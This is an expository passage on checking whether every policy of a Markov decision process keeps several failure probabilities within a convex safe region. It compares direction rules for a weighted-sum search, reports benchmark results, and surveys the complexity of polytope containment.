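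In this example, only the gauge rule gives a direction that proves safety in one step. Suppose that every policy has failure probabilities (0.15, 0.05). The gauge rule's weights give p₁ + p₂ ≤ 0.2, which proves safety. The Euclidean rule's half-space, 2p₁ + p₂ ≤ 0.35, still contains (0.05, 0.25), and the cube rule's half-space, p₁ ≤ 0.15, still contains (0.15, 0.25). Both points are outside the safe region, so those rules need further steps.

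More generally, if S has flat sides, the gauge rule can always choose the weights of one of them. It then needs at most one weighted-sum step per side.

No rule is best every time. In the example with two actions and θ = 0.0001, one step with equal weights is enough, but all three rules take three steps. They first test the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), because these are the farthest corners of the initial U. The third step uses weights of about (0.64, 0.36).

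The rules also differ in how much computation they require. If S is the set of points p with f(p) ≤ θ, where f is smooth and convex, the cube and gauge rules find q* by bisection, repeatedly halving the range of a single number. The gradient of f at q* then gives the weights, although the cube rule first sets some of the gradient's entries to zero. The Euclidean rule has to solve a convex optimisation problem to find the nearest point of S.

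### Why the loop makes progress

With exact weighted-sum steps, each round either removes the farthest corner x* or finds an unsafe policy. All three rules give weights w with w·x* > h_S(w). If no policy has a weighted sum above h_S(w), the new half-space excludes x*. Otherwise, some policy's value vector is outside S, and the loop returns "unsafe".

The loop must also end if all policies are safe with some margin m, meaning that every failure probability could rise by m at the same time without any policy becoming unsafe. The half-space from each round then excludes every point within m of that round's farthest corner in all entries. The farthest corners of any two rounds therefore differ by more than m in some entry. If we divide the space of probabilities into cubes with sides of length m, each cube contains at most one of these corners. For m = 0.01, the limit is 10,000 rounds with two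 kinds of failure and 10²⁰ with ten, so it is useful only when there are few kinds of failure.

Without a margin, numerical error can keep the loop from ever returning "safe". For example, when θ is exactly 0.000082, the second action lies on the boundary of the safe region. If every upper bound u is even slightly too high, U always contains a point just beyond that boundary.

### Experiments

Bao and colleagues tested the rules on three families of MDPs: exploring a grid with dangerous cells, a robot carrying out a series of tasks, and routing data packets through a network. Each family has four models, with 4, 6, 8 and 10 kinds of failure. Each model has two safe regions, one expected to be safe and one expected to be unsafe, which gives 24 problems. The model checker Storm carried out the weighted-sum steps, and the loop stopped after at most 50 of them.

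All the safe regions limit a function of the form

f(p) = (1/2m) Σ_j (r_j² + r_j),

where r_j is a weighted sum of the failure probabilities divided by a reference value, and m is the number of such sums. The penalty for each sum grows faster the larger it gets.

For comparison, Bao and colleagues ran two versions of the 2012 search with direction rules by Lammel and Küfer. These rules select directions that narrow the gap between the inner and outer approximations, without taking the safe region into account. Each total in the table covers 12 problems, including those the method did not solve.

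| Method | Safe: solved | Steps | Seconds | Unsafe: solved | Steps | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean rule | 10 | 247 | 3,317 | 12 | 58 | 89 |
| Cube rule | 9 | 284 | 894 | 12 | 58 | 63 |
| Gauge rule | 12 | 78 | 105 | 12 | 24 | 35 |
| 2012 search, epsilon version | 5 | 441 | 4,881 | 9 | 209 | 1,950 |
| 2012 search, gauge version | 9 | 312 | 4,161 | 9 | 190 | 1,896 |

The gauge rule solved all 24 problems and was the fastest in both groups. On the safe problems, it took about a third as many steps as the Euclidean rule and about 3 per cent as much time. Unsafe problems took less time because finding one unsafe policy is enough, whereas a proof of safety has to cover the whole boundary.

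On the safe problems, the Euclidean rule spent 92 per cent of its running time choosing directions, or about 12 seconds per step. Everything else, including the analysis of the MDP, took about one second per step. Choosing a direction is slow partly because of the convex optimisation, but also because every rule has to list the corners of U to find the farthest one. With ten kinds of failure, U can have about 11,000 corners after 12 steps and more than 4 million after 50. A rule that needs fewer steps therefore also takes less time per step on average.

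The benefit varied between problem families. On the safe routing problem with ten kinds of failure, the gauge rule finished after 12 steps, while all the other methods reached the 50-step limit. On the safe robot problem of the same size, all three rules took 11 steps. On the unsafe routing problem, both versions of the 2012 search found a bad policy in their first step, while the gauge rule took 7 steps. Two of the unsolved cases, one for the Euclidean rule and one for the cube rule, failed numerically rather than reaching the step limit.

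Bao and colleagues found no existing benchmarks for this problem, so they made their own. They call their experiments preliminary. All 24 safe regions come from one formula, so the results may not carry over to regions of other shapes. The researchers suspect that the best rule depends on how stretched the safe region is.

### Why curved safe regions are hard

Minimising a convex function f over the achievable region takes polynomial time, but testing whether the region lies inside {p : f(p) ≤ θ} requires maximising f. Unlike a local minimum, a local maximum of f need not be the overall maximum. For the three-route robot, x² + y² is 16 at A, lower at every nearby achievable point, and 16 again at C. In general, every corner can be a local maximum, including corners where f is below its overall maximum.

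Freund and Orlin (1985), in *On the Complexity of Four Polyhedral Set Containment Problems*, analysed several versions of the containment problem, including whether a polytope lies inside a ball. According to *Containment problems for polytopes and spectrahedra* (2012), deciding this is co-NP-hard when the polytope is given by its sides, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP.

Even when all the sides of the safe region S are flat, the way it is described affects how hard the check is. *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (2019) summarises the four cases, in which each polytope is given by either its sides or its corners. Checking containment is co-NP-complete if the inner polytope is given by its sides and the outer one by its corners, and takes polynomial time in the other three cases. A designer who specifies S as all mixtures of some approved vectors could face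 a much harder problem than one who lists its sides. A polytope with few corners can have exponentially many sides.

Similarly, *Fixed Parameter Complexity and Approximability of Norm Maximization* (2013) reports that finding the smallest ball containing an origin-symmetric polytope is NP-hard for Euclidean distance. If distance means the largest difference in any coordinate, the problem takes polynomial time, because the ball is then a cube with only two faces per dimension.

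These theorems concern general polytopes, but the problem is also hard for simple MDPs. Take a network of n nodes. The MDP draws a node i at random, and the policy then puts it in group 1 or group 2, which ends the run in failure state i or i′. A deterministic policy thus splits the network into two groups. For each link between nodes i and j, let f include the term

n²[(p_i + p_j′)² + (p_i′ + p_j)²].

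This term is 4 if the policy separates the two nodes and 2 if it keeps them together. If the network has L links and the policy separates the ends of c of them, f equals 2L + 2c. So every policy is safe for θ = 2L + 2k exactly when no split separates the ends of more than k links. Finding the largest number of links whose ends a split can separate is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard. If three nodes are all linked to one another, a split can separate the ends of at most two links, so the largest value of f is 10.

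The construction needs two kinds of failure per node, and the problem is often easier when there are few kinds. *Sum of Squares Certificates for Containment of H-polytopes in V-polytopes* (2014) shows that checking whether an H-polytope lies inside a V-polytope, which is co-NP-complete in general, takes polynomial time if the dimension is fixed. This result doesn't carry over directly to MDPs, because an MDP's description doesn't include a list of its achievable region's sides, and the number of sides can be superpolynomial even with two kinds of failure.

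However, a designer can get an approximate answer in polynomial time for any fixed number of failure kinds. The designer multiplies the vectors on Etessami and colleagues' approximate Pareto curve by 1 + ε, so that every policy's failure probabilities are no higher than those in one of the scaled vectors. If all the scaled vectors are in S, every policy is safe. If not, some policy is unsafe or would become unsafe if its failure probabilities were multiplied by 1 + ε.

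In the example with two actions and θ = 0.00009, an ε of 1 per cent raises the larger of the two values from 0.000082 to 0.0000836, which is still within the limit. An ε of 5 per cent raises it to 0.0000904, which is above the limit, so the test is inconclusive.
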